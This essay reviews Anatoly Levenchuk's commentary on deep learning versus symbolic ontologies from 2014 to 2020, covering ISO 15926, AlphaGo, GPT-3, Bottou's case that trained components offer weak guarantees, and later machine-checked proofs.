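# Anatoly Levenchuk's commentary on deep learning, 2014 to 2020

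## Levenchuk, his blog and the ideas behind the debate

Anatoly Levenchuk is a Russian management consultant, systems engineer and teacher who blogs in Russian under the name ailev. From 2014 to 2020 he commented on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains large neural networks on examples. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, a match that Taylor (2016) recounts in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*. In 2020, the last year of the period, the company OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3.

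Levenchuk followed deep learning as an engineer, not an AI researcher. In 2014, his firm was publishing software for the older approach to AI, in which people write knowledge as explicit rules and definitions. This background is much of what makes his commentary interesting.

### Consulting, systems engineering and teaching

Levenchuk earned a chemistry degree at Rostov State University, worked in its computing centre and ran a group of programmers at a medical college before moving into consulting in Moscow in 1989, according to TechInvestLab's *Levenchuk Anatoly*, a short biography from 2000. For most of the 1990s he worked on the infrastructure of Russia's new securities market: share registrars, depositories, disclosure systems and some of the country's first financial websites. In August 1999 he founded TechInvestLab as an internet incubator. It later became the consulting firm in which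 he and Victor Agroskin are partners.

TechInvestLab's *About Us* lists Levenchuk's consulting clients, including Rosenergoatom, which operates Russia's nuclear power stations, the nuclear research institute VNIIAES and the shipbuilding company Sudoexport. These organisations need systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, designing and testing complex systems as wholes. A nuclear power station is an especially hard case because a very large number of components from many suppliers have to work together for decades. Ontolog Forum's profile *Anatoly Levenchuk* lists him as principal consultant to the nuclear industry's systems engineering reform from 2008 to 2011, and to a "semantic equipment catalog" for shipbuilding in 2011. ("Semantic" here means that a computer can process the meaning of the entries as well as store their text.) Profiles like these come from a consultant's own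 circle and list roles rather than results, so they are good evidence of what he worked on but not of how well it went.

He also founded the Russian chapter of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional society. He was the chapter's president for two years and then became its research director.

Teaching gradually took up more of his time. *Левенчук Анатолий*, his speaker page for the software testing conference SQA Days, describes about a decade of university courses on systems thinking, along with textbooks, exercises and online courses, and names him as scientific head of the School of System Management. He teaches systems thinking largely as training in what to notice. *Towards a Third-Generation Systems Ontology*, an essay he wrote after 2020, illustrates this with a pair of scissors, which consist of a cutting unit and a handle for the person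 cutting paper, but of two halves and a screw for the factory. Both descriptions are correct, and a project goes wrong when people mix them up. In two talks titled "Systems thinking 2020", given in August and October 2020, he placed the subject inside an "intelligence stack", his name for a set of general disciplines that strengthen thinking.

### The Laboratory Log

Levenchuk's LiveJournal blog is titled "Лабораторный журнал", which an undated Ontolog Forum profile translates as "Laboratory Log". The profile lists more than 3,000 subscribers, a small audience for popular technology writing but a sizeable one for long Russian texts on engineering method. According to the conference page, he had kept the blog for almost 20 years.

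Levenchuk uses the blog as its title suggests, as a laboratory log, where a researcher writes down and dates work in progress before knowing how it will turn out. For example, on 4 November 2022 Levenchuk (2022) sent *Towards the ontology of third generation systems approach* to the Ontolog Forum's mailing list, calling it his "best effort" and warning that the references were not very academic. A reworked version appeared on the blog, unusually in English, and a paper on the same subject followed in 2023. The blog version also sets out a view of knowledge that suits a log. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he treats ideas about the world as guesses, to "take seriously" as long as they survive criticism and to correct when they fail.

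Levenchuk's old posts are dated, so readers can check them as forecasts, which they can't do with most conversation about AI. But an entry in a notebook may be a passing thought, and it would be unfair to hold him to it as if it were the conclusion of a paper.

Levenchuk's informal writing is full of slang. He often calls a neural network a "нейросетка", a diminutive of the ordinary Russian term. In *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом*, a forum post from about May 2025, he reports with amusement that one of the big networks finally knew something about him and did not invent a career for him as a famous footballer. He then hesitates over how to describe what the network does, and settles on "compute", certainly not "say".

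### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples. Nobody writes the rules. The network's basic unit is the neuron, and Архипенко (2017), in *Нейронные сети*, a lecture on text processing, gives its formula:

y = f(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b)

The x values are the inputs, each w is the weight on one input, b is a constant, and f is a function applied to the sum. Training the neuron means adjusting w and b.

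The smallest case has one input and one weight, with b and f left out, so y = wx. Suppose the neuron has to estimate the price of a piece of cable from its length, and the only example is an invoice showing 2 metres for 6 euros. The weight starts at an arbitrary value, say 2.

The neuron's estimate is 2 × 2 = 4 euros, so the error is 4 − 6 = −2. The training procedure uses the slope of the squared error to determine which way to move the weight and how far. If t is the true price and E = ½(wx − t)², the slope of E with respect to w is (wx − t) × x, here −2 × 2 = −4. The negative slope means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The procedure subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from the weight, so w goes from 2 to 2.4.

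With the new weight, the estimate is 4.80 euros and the error is −1.20. Another round gives a weight of 2.64 and an estimate of 5.28. Each round removes 40 percent of the remaining error, so the weight gradually approaches 3, the price per metre, without a programmer entering that number.

This procedure is called gradient descent, and it works the same way on a network of any size. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, where the outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. In such a network, the function f must be non-linear (its graph must not be a straight line). Otherwise the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. To find the slope for a weight deep inside the network, the procedure works backwards from the final error, one layer at a time.

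Two consequences of the method recur throughout the dispute about it. First, the network can only be as good as its examples. If some invoices include a delivery charge, the one-weight neuron will learn a wrong price per metre, with no sign of the error. Second, the result is hard to interpret. The weight in the cable example has an obvious meaning, but a large network has billions of weights, and an engineer who inspects one of them learns almost nothing.

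A language model applies the same procedure to text. Кудрявцев (2025), in *Основы практического применения больших языковых моделей (LLM) в научно-технической деятельности*, a set of slides for scientists, defines a large language model as a statistical model, trained on huge amounts of text, that can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "the pump stopped because its seal was", the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and training raises the probability of the one that really came next. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the examples. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats. GPT-2 and GPT-3 do this with a transformer, a network design introduced by Google researchers in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer updates this list by mixing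 in numbers from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each text. For the word "its" in the example, a well-trained network can draw heavily on "pump" and hardly at all on "because". This mechanism, called attention, connects words that are far apart and lets a computer process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which made training on very large collections practical.

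### How a symbolic system reaches a conclusion

Symbolic methods are AI built from explicit rules, logic and definitions that people write and can read. An equipment catalogue makes a good example, since catalogues of this sort were Levenchuk's business. Suppose that engineers have written four statements into the system:

- Every centrifugal pump is a pump.
- Naphtha is a flammable liquid.
- Every pump that handles a flammable liquid must have an explosion-proof motor.
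- A type S motor is not explosion-proof.

A supplier now adds an entry for a centrifugal pump, P-101, which will handle naphtha and has a type S motor. The program derives from the first statement that P-101 is a pump, and from the second that it handles a flammable liquid. The third statement then requires P-101 to have an explosion-proof motor, which the fourth contradicts. The program rejects the entry and can print the four statements that led to the rejection.

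The program needed no examples to do this. It will treat every pump the same way, and if the safety rule changes, an engineer edits one line. But it cannot handle anything the engineers left out. If the supplier writes "centrifugal unit" and no statement links that phrase to pumps, the derivation never starts. A blank field also stops the derivation. Many formal systems make an "open world" assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so an entry that omits the motor type produces no contradiction.

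The vocabulary behind such rules is called an ontology. In engineering and computing, this term from philosophy means an explicit, often formal, specification of the kinds of objects in a domain and their relations. Levenchuk's essay takes up a standard definition from the computing literature, "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". The word "shared" matters most to industry, because a designer, a pump maker and a plant operator can exchange data only if all three mean the same thing by "pump".

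### ISO 15926 and the .15926 editor

ISO 15926 is an international standard meant to fix a shared vocabulary for process plants, such as refineries and oil platforms. Its second part, which ISO (2003) describes as "a conceptual data model for computer representation of technical information about process plants", covers everything from requirements to the selection of equipment. In the talk *Practical ISO 15926, interoperability with RDF/OWL*, Paap (2010), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, calls the standard a neutral layer for integrating data. Without such a layer, ten programs that exchange data directly need a translator for each pair, 45 in all, and an eleventh program needs ten more. With it, each program needs only one adapter. Shipbuilders have a similar problem, and *A Method for the Construction of ISO 15926-based Library for Equipment*, by Mun, Li and colleagues (2010) in Korea,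 proposes exchanging the outfitting data of ships in this way.

The standard is demanding to use. Its data model treats physical objects as extended in time as well as in space, and Levenchuk's essay states the principle that two objects occupying the same place in space-time are the same object. Suppose fitters install a pump at the position labelled P-101 in a plant in 2012 and replace it with another in 2016. On this view, the first pump's life from 2012 to 2016 and the history of P-101 over those years are the same object. This makes it possible to look up in a database which pump was at P-101 in 2014, which an operator investigating a failure may need to know.

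TechInvestLab wrote a tool for this work, the .15926 Editor (pronounced "dot 15926"). TechInvestLab's *15926 Editor* page describes it as a tool for exploring existing reference data, verifying it and creating more, partly by automatic conversion from other sources. Reference data is the domain ontologies, which define particular kinds of pump or valve under the standard's general categories. In version 1.2, of November 2012, users could write their own queries and checks in Python and test a set of definitions for violations, according to Ontolog Forum. The firm wanted the editor to become for ISO 15926 what Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, was for data in OWL, the web's ontology language. It released the source code under an open licence.

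Even with the tool, somebody still had to read each technical document and restate it in formal terms, and this labour remained the main cost. CMC MSU's *Сопровождение онтологий* (2026), a Moscow State University lecture, names high cost and poor scalability as the weaknesses of the ontologies that experts wrote by hand in the 1990s. TechInvestLab faced the same problem twenty years later. In 2013 it published TabLan, a table format in which an analyst could restate a document for the editor to convert. A year earlier it had begun a project with the language technology company ABBYY to automate the modelling. According to TechInvestLab, the partners compared the structures that ABBYY's Compreno software extracted from an engineering text with formal models prepared by hand.

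Levenchuk had a stake in both sides of the debate over learning versus hand-written knowledge. He had put years of work into formal ontologies, but the firm he ran was already looking for a machine to take over the slowest part of making them, and a network that learned from text was an obvious candidate. In September 2014, TechInvestLab was still updating the editor's page with a new test version. That month FIATECH, an American industry consortium, saw a demonstration of the task in the pump example, which was to state what data a buyer requires about a piece of equipment and check whether the manufacturer's data conform.

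## From AlphaGo to GPT-3: the pace of progress and the place of symbolic methods

In November 2022, Levenchuk wrote that work on formal ontologies in systems engineering had peaked between 2008 and 2013, and that interest then "faded a bit". People stopped regarding ontologies as an advance in AI, he wrote, and renaming them "knowledge graphs" did not help. (A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of objects joined by relations, for example a pump joined to the liquid it handles.) In his view, the semantic web, a plan to make statements on web pages readable by programs, never became the mainstream of the internet, although its supporters had expected it to, and semantic technologies "remain niche".

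Levenchuk wrote this account two years after GPT-3, when the outcome was plain, so it does not count as a forecast. It also cannot establish how well he judged the pace of progress at the time, or what he then thought about the dangers. But his claim that AI advanced without formal ontologies can be checked against the results of those years.

The peak he describes coincides with his own busiest years in the field, from the nuclear industry's reform in 2008 to his firm's ontology editor in 2012, so he saw the subject closely but perhaps narrowly. Outside heavy engineering, some of this technology spread widely. Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012 and used it to fill the boxes of facts beside search results, and hospitals in many countries record diagnoses with SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with formal definitions. "Niche" is therefore too strong a word for how the technology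 was used, though it is a fairer one for where AI researchers were looking for progress.

By his dates, interest in ontologies declined before AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared, so neither can have caused the decline. A more likely turning point is the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, won by a deep network for which nobody had written definitions of objects such as cats. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

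### AlphaGo's networks and its search

Games made later progress easier for the public to follow. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced DeepMind's Go program that January. They placed it in a line of game-playing programs that ran from noughts and crosses in 1952 through checkers and chess to DeepMind's own work of 2014, in which programs learned dozens of Atari games from raw pixels. The programmers did not give these programs definitions of a ball or a paddle, which is where an ontologist would have started.

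Go was harder than chess because it has more possible moves. A player typically has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and a Go game lasts much longer. If a program could narrow each choice to ten sensible moves, the same four-move search would need only 10,000 sequences. Specifying those ten was difficult because strong players often can't state the rules they use to pick a move.

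DeepMind's researchers trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. This network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. They then had versions of the network play one another and used the outcomes to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position.

The program combined these networks with a tree search, an explicit record of moves, replies and further replies. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

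Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result the search has found so far for the move, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and two moves have the same average result, 0.45. Move A has a probability of 0.6 and has been tried five times, so its score is 0.45 + 0.6/6 = 0.55. Move B has a probability of 0.3 and has been tried once, so its score is 0.45 + 0.3/2 = 0.60. The search examines B next, although the policy network rated A twice as likely. When the search reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with the value network and a fast simulated game, then updates the averages along the path. After many thousands of these rounds, it plays the move it has tried most.

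AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The win came "considerably sooner than anyone expected", including players and programmers, according to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol history in the making* (2016), written when AlphaGo led 3–0 and had already won the match. A few years earlier, the best Go programs had played at amateur level.

Either side of the argument over symbolic methods can cite AlphaGo. Serious Science's *Neural Networks* describes it as a hybrid, in which a network approximates a player's intuition and a search algorithm calculates only the moves that the network predicts to be good. The search tree is symbolic, since a programmer wrote its rules and an engineer can read off which replies the program considered. But an ontology contains what experts know about a domain, and AlphaGo had little of that in written form. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, had less. It learned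 from the rules of Go and play against itself, without any human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind kept the tree search, but AlphaGo Zero did not need human knowledge of good play.

That supports Levenchuk's later account, but the evidence comes from Go, which has short, undisputed rules and which a computer can play millions of times overnight. Engineers can't learn which valves matter in a nuclear power station the same way, because they can't run it through millions of accidents.

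The speed of the result also made longer-term forecasts harder to dismiss. In May 2016, Vladimir Shakirov's *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* compared leading researchers' predictions of human-level AI, which varied very widely. Andrew Ng was the most pessimistic, Geoffrey Hinton was in between, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was among the optimists. Shakirov himself thought superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. By May 2026, when the ten years ended, AI outdid human experts at some kinds of intellectual work but still fell short at others. His forecast was therefore early if "superhuman" means better at everything, though it was much closer than the view that the question wasn't worth asking.

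### The case for a hybrid

The best-known objection to relying on learning alone came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits of the method, including that deep networks needed enormous numbers of examples, transferred poorly to changed conditions, made little use of existing knowledge and were hard to inspect. Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but as one tool combined with symbolic methods.

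Two of his examples bear directly on the purpose of an ontology. One came from the Atari work. A network could master Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and then fail after a small change such as moving the paddle slightly higher. Marcus concluded that the network had learned what to do in the situations it had encountered, but not what a paddle was. A written definition of a paddle doesn't include its height on the screen, so a program that reasoned from the definition would not have this problem.

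The other example was an invented word, "schmister", which Marcus defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately work out whether she has any schmisters, and a symbolic system can express it in one line. Marcus argued that a deep network of that time had no comparable way to learn an abstraction from an explicit definition and would need a great many examples instead.

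People who worked on ontologies made similar arguments. In a message to several mailing lists, including the Ontolog Forum's, Raggett (2019), of the web standards body W3C, called for combining symbolic approaches with "sub-symbolic" ones, such as neural networks, in which no single element stands for a concept. He pointed to ACT-R, a model of human thinking by the psychologist John R. Anderson, which attaches statistics to graphs and rules. Raggett added that people evidently handle rich structures of meaning when they use language, and that their brains do so with networks of nerve cells. That last point can also be used against his proposal, because an artificial network might likewise come to build such structures without anyone adding a symbolic part by hand.

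A more practical argument for symbolic methods was the shortage of data in some fields. Serious Science notes that examples are scarce in some areas of knowledge, which limits the use of networks there, while large ontologies already exist for various fields. Levenchuk's clients were in this position. A plant operator, for example, may own only one reactor of a given type but have a thick file of requirements for it.

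### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the written definition

OpenAI's language models were an unexpected challenge to Marcus's argument, since nobody had designed them to learn definitions. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and had learned from the text of about 8 million web pages. It could continue a news story for several paragraphs in fluent English. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text, but released it that November. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with largely the same design and 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

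The important finding was that users could give the larger model, GPT-3, a new task without the retraining that earlier networks needed. A user could put a description of the task and a few solved examples into the text that the model was to continue, and it would often carry on the pattern correctly with its weights unchanged. An engineer could, for instance, list three suppliers' phrases beside their standard terms, then add "centrifugal unit" for the model to match with "pump", the link that the symbolic catalogue lacked.

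OpenAI's researchers also tried something close to the schmister test. They gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word, such as "farduddle", which meant jumping up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence that used it. GPT-3 wrote a sensible one. This was easier than Marcus's test, because using a word plausibly is easier than working out what follows from its definition. Still, GPT-3 was learning from a single explicit statement, only two years after Marcus's paper.

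Other tests supported his doubts. When the researchers tested GPT-3 on addition, it got every two-digit problem right, about 80 percent of three-digit problems and only about a quarter of four-digit ones. A pocket calculator applies the same written rule to numbers of any length. GPT-3 had evidently learned from text either part of the rule or something that resembles it for short numbers, and nothing in its answers showed where this stopped working. An engineer who needs to know that every pump in a catalogue meets a safety requirement can't accept that uncertainty, even if the average accuracy is high.

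GPT-3 thus weakened the case for ontologies as the way to get a machine to handle ordinary language, but it had much less effect on the case for using them for checking.

### What Levenchuk kept

Levenchuk did not give up ontology. His firm had built its ontology tools for computers, but by 2022 his attention had moved to people. In the blog version of his text, he describes making an ontology as "attention management". With an explicit model, a person knows which objects to look for in a project and doesn't just notice whatever stands out. At the time, several hundred people a week were learning to do this in his school's courses.

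The reason for the move is hard to establish. His 2020 talks on systems thinking came within months of GPT-3, but he had already been teaching the subject for years. When he wrote the 2022 text, he still wanted a formal foundation and looked for it in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations between them. The text therefore does not mark a conversion from symbols to networks.

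Levenchuk did change the place he gave to symbols. For the third generation of his systems approach, he proposed to move from static models and passive data to computers as physical devices that perceive and alter their surroundings. Taking in data and outputting a result in symbols then becomes a special case. As evidence for the physical theory behind this, he cited an experiment in which a "hybrot", a hybrid of living nerve cells and electronics, learned to play the video game Pong. The theory holds that systems which persist act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they measure. Levenchuk counts the experiment among the theory's strongest confirmations. That seems generous, because the experiment shows that nerve cells in a dish can adapt to feedback, which other theories of learning would also predict. Still, his use of it shows how far he had moved from the equipment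 catalogue, since by 2022 a system that learns was one of his central examples.

### Networks that write symbols

In June 2020, while GPT-3 was drawing attention to fluent text, Shkotin (2020) reminded the Ontolog Forum of a neural network that researchers had trained to integrate mathematical formulas. It was faster than conventional algorithms but not always correct, and the researchers checked its answers by differentiating them.

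The arrangement works because integration is much harder than differentiation, its reverse. Integrating a formula often requires guessing a suitable trick, while differentiating one only requires applying fixed rules. Suppose the network is asked to integrate x cos x and outputs x sin x + cos x. Differentiating this gives sin x + x cos x − sin x, which is x cos x, so the answer is right. If the output had been x sin x − cos x, the derivative would have been x cos x + 2 sin x, and the program would have rejected it. A mistake by the network therefore wastes a little time but does no other harm. Because differentiation is easy, the researchers could also create training examples by generating random formulas, differentiating them, and giving the network each pair in reverse.

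By 2024, networks were also writing formal proofs for a program to check. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs in the formal language Lean. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof had up to three days for a problem, longer than the contestants had, and people first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Its design descends from AlphaGo's, with a network that suggests the next steps of a proof and a search that tries them.

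Formalising a proof means restating every definition and step in a language with exact rules, so that a separate program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. The checker is a symbolic system, like the one that rejected the pump with the wrong motor. It contains no learned weights, and its result does not depend on how the proof was produced. Levenchuk's Popperian view of knowledge similarly separates guesses from criticism, though a proof checker tests guesses far more strictly than any engineering project does.

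This gives Marcus some support, because explicit logic makes the result certain and nobody has to trust the network. Yet the hybrid differs from the one that many ontologists had hoped for, in which people write down the knowledge and a program reasons from it. People still wrote the definitions and translated the problems, but the network wrote the proofs in formal language. Levenchuk's firm had tried with ABBYY to automate the writing of formal text.

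His 2022 judgment therefore needs amending. He was right that hand-written ontologies had stopped driving AI forward, and nothing since has reversed that. But formal specifications had stayed niche in large part because they took so much effort to write, and in mathematics networks now do some of that writing. Engineering may change more slowly. Mathematicians already agree on what a prime number is, whereas a designer and a pump maker may still mean different things by "pump". A checker will accept a flawless derivation from a wrong definition, and it can't determine whether the liquid in the pipe at P-101 is naphtha.

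## What machine learning meant for engineering practice

In 2016, Levenchuk set out his view of the practical side of machine learning in slides titled "Machine Learning Engineering", written for DeepHack, a Russian deep learning hackathon, and INCOSE, the systems engineers' society. A typical hackathon entrant could train a network but had never kept one running for ten years. A typical INCOSE member, used to power stations and ships, was more likely to know how to keep a system running that long than how to train a network.

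### Science, engineering or art

Levenchuk asks in the slides whether machine learning is a science, research, engineering or an art, and argues that the answer matters for funding, teaching and hiring. Suppose a team has trained a network to find cracks in photographs of welds. A research funder may be satisfied with a paper, but a plant operator will also pay somebody to keep the network working after the cameras change. A university that treats machine learning as engineering has to teach testing and maintenance as well as theory. If machine learning is an art, an employer can only look for talent, because nobody can list what a qualified person should know.

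The title of the slides suggests his own answer. He also compares when systems engineering, software engineering and machine learning engineering got their names. Bell Telephone Laboratories used the term "systems engineering" in the 1940s, and "software engineering" spread after a NATO conference in 1968, where participants discussed why large programs arrived late and full of errors. People had done both kinds of work for years before the terms existed. By this comparison, machine learning in 2016 was roughly where programming was in 1968. That seems fair, though naming a field isn't enough to make it a discipline, and large programs continued to arrive late for decades after 1968.

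A central claim in the slides, that machine learning disrupts software engineering, comes from Léon Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook. In *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bottou (2015) also said that machine learning is an exact science, an experimental science and engineering all at once, and that this is fine as long as people don't mix the standards of proof. A theorem stays true forever, a theory in physics lasts until new facts contradict it, and an engineer's claim is true if the thing works. His example of mixing them is a researcher who reasons that a theory must be true because the software works well.

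### Why a trained component offers a weaker guarantee

Bottou's argument starts from ordinary engineering. A car has about 30,000 parts and an aeroplane about 3 million, too many for anyone to think about every screw, so engineers rely on specifications. A standard screw has a known size and strength, so a wing designer can use it without studying the alloy. Sometimes a specification leaves out something that matters, and the designer has to examine the part itself. The more often this happens, the less complex the machines people can build.

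This is less of a problem in software, because a program is close to a mathematical proof. The Debian operating system has about 400 million lines of code. Bottou concedes that lines of code are not comparable with screws, but programmers build enormous systems by trusting one another's modules. He uses the word "contract" for the behavior a module guarantees to its users.

A sorting routine has a strong contract, meaning that it puts any list in order, so a programmer can use it for purposes its author never imagined. A trained object recogniser used for a new purpose may produce nonsense, because the new pictures may not resemble the ones its makers tested it on. Collecting new data and retraining may or may not help. When a vendor advertises a recogniser with less than 1 percent errors, the figure describes its results on a particular set of test pictures and is no guarantee of its accuracy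 on different ones.

This weakness comes from the task, so better programmers would not solve it. Someone can write an algorithm that checks whether a shape is all in one piece and prove it correct, because that property has an exact mathematical definition. Developers use learning to recognize a drawing of a mouse because they can't specify exactly what counts as one, and without a specification they can't prove the result correct.

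Combining such parts can make a system less reliable than any one of them. In an invented example, a company uses three networks to turn scanned plant drawings into data. One reads the labels, another recognises the symbols for pumps and valves, and a third traces the pipes between them. Each is right on 95 percent of drawings, their errors are independent, and a usable result needs all three to be right. The system is then right on 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of the drawings, or about 86 percent. With twenty such components, it would be right on about 36 percent.

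Systems engineers have multiplied the reliabilities of valves and relays in this way for decades, so the arithmetic would not have surprised Levenchuk's INCOSE audience. The new difficulty is that engineers can rely so little on the 95 percent figure. A valve's rating holds within a stated range of pressure and temperature, which an operator can check on gauges. The network's rating holds for drawings like those in the test set, and no gauge measures how similar a new drawing is to them. If a new client's drafting style cuts each network to 80 percent, the system falls to about 51 percent, possibly without any error message. The calculation also assumes that the networks fail independently. If the same faint scans defeat all three networks, their errors overlap and the system does better than 86 percent.

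One of Bottou's suggestions for strengthening the contract was to let a component decline to answer, and to measure how many cases it can cover reliably instead of its average accuracy. Suppose each network in the illustration answers on 80 percent of drawings and is right on 99 percent of those. If the refusals are independent too, all three answer on about half the drawings, and 97 percent of those results are correct. People have to do the other half, but they know which drawings those are. The 99 percent still depends on the new drawings resembling the old ones.

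### When the modules learn from one another

The weak contract concerns a model trained once and then left unchanged. The problem gets worse when several modules keep learning inside the same system, which Bottou illustrated with two teams working on one website.

The red team chooses which items to recommend. It shows a small share of items at random, because it can't discover that users like something it has never shown them. The blue team chooses fonts and colours to emphasise whatever users will probably click. Its model soon learns that the random recommendations are not very good, and prints them in a smaller font. Users then click them even less. The red team studies the clicks, concludes that there is little left to discover, and cuts back its experiments. When it tries to improve its own model, it gets worse test results, so it believes it got the model right the first time.

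Neither team has made a mistake by its own standards. The output of each learning module depends on its training data, and the data depend on every other module. Bottou rejected the obvious remedy, a manager who pays attention to both teams, because it does not scale beyond a few teams.

A systems engineer would recognise this situation. Levenchuk's undated slides *Системное мышление в инженерии предприятий* ("Systems thinking in enterprise engineering"), probably from between 2016 and 2018 judging by the standards they list, give the textbook principle that elements interact and behave differently inside a system than outside it. On another slide, Levenchuk jokes about the term "life cycle" beside a diagram of a parasitic fluke, pointing out that engineered systems don't grow by themselves or lay eggs. Modules that retrain on one another's output come close to growing by themselves, which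 makes them an awkward fit for a discipline that expects a design to stay as the designer left it.

### Who else saw the problem

Levenchuk noticed this trouble early, but people who built these systems for a living had already described it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google treated it as a maintenance problem. Technical debt is the future work a team creates by taking a shortcut now. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems build up this debt quickly and unnoticed, because a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also estimated that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

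Programmers were also discussing what machine learning meant for engineering. In a 2016 conference talk, *Machine Learning Models*, Boguta, who built AI tools at Twitter, called trained models a new kind of software artefact that forces engineers to rethink testing, version control and modularity. The diagnosis in Levenchuk's slides was therefore not original, and he credited Bottou for the main part of it. His contribution was to bring it to systems engineers while most of them could still regard neural networks as outside their field.

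INCOSE's own events give a rough idea of how far ahead Levenchuk was. Three years after his slides, Zielinski (2019) presented *Machine learning is a Systems Engineering problem* at an INCOSE conference in Minnesota. Zielinski managed systems engineers at the medical device maker Boston Scientific, and still spent much of the talk on basic vocabulary, such as the difference between a training set and a test set. He also cited Sculley and colleagues.

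Zielinski gave more practical advice than Bottou. He warned that a single accuracy figure can be worthless. If 20 biopsies in 1,000 contain cancer, a program that always answers "negative" is right 98 percent of the time but finds no cancer. He also showed how to decide what to fix. Suppose people have a 1 percent error rate on a task. A network with error rates of 9 percent on its training examples and 10 percent on new ones has not learned even the training examples, so a larger model may help but more data will not. If the rates are 2 percent and 10 percent, the network needs more data. Choosing the wrong remedy can waste months. Zielinski gave systems engineers the jobs of shortening each round of training and testing, finding new data, and asking how long the data will stay valid.

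Medical regulators had a partial answer to the problem of modules that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, and a later change was likely to need a new review. Locking a model would have stopped the blue team's fonts from drifting, but it also prevents the model from improving and doesn't help when a hospital's patients differ from those in the test set.

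### What Levenchuk told engineers to learn

The slides on enterprise engineering list machine learning engineering as a specialised practice, alongside model-based systems engineering, with systems thinking first in the list. For Levenchuk, a practice is a discipline plus a technology, meaning competent performers who have the tools the discipline needs. He asked in brackets, beside the word for performers, whether all of them are people.

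He justified this order by how quickly each kind of knowledge goes out of date. The thinking of engineers and managers changes quickly with fashion, systems thinking and computational thinking change slowly, and the foundations of rational thought change least. By this reasoning, an engineer with limited time should focus on the subjects that change slowly and expect to relearn the rest.

By August 2020 this had become the "intelligence stack" of his talk "Systems thinking 2020". Levenchuk's stack consists of things a person learns, whereas AI companies usually use "stack" to mean layers of technology, from chips up to applications. The talk's abstract on the SQA Days conference site describes systems thinking as a way to manage collective attention in complex projects, so that specialists from different professions can work together without losing sight of the whole. Bottou's red and blue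 teams lacked such a method, although a shared vocabulary would have helped them only if someone had used it to ask what the other team's model was learning from.

A July 2023 list of the stack's sixteen practices, which postdates the period covered here, includes systems engineering, ontology, logic, algorithmics, physics and ethics, but not machine learning. The omission fits his argument about fashions, but it would also be expected from the head of a school that sold courses in systems thinking. The evidence that the training works is weak. At the June 2020 conference, a colleague, Sergei Pchelyakov, offered a follow-up talk about a project that was 20 percent behind at its midpoint and, with these methods, finished almost 20 percent early. A single project with nothing to compare it to can't show that the methods caused the improvement.

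### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Since then, written components have gained much stronger guarantees, partly with the help of trained ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

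The researchers started with fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A passed test covers only the inputs tried. The researchers restated the expected outcome as a claim about every possible input, Claude wrote a formal proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for any input under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

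Claude is a trained component with a weak contract, but the checker makes up for that, as it did for AlphaProof. Kleppmann (2025) expected in *Prediction* that this arrangement would make formal verification mainstream. By November 2026, Keles (2026) judged in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it had, but remained wary of trusting a system only because somebody had verified it.

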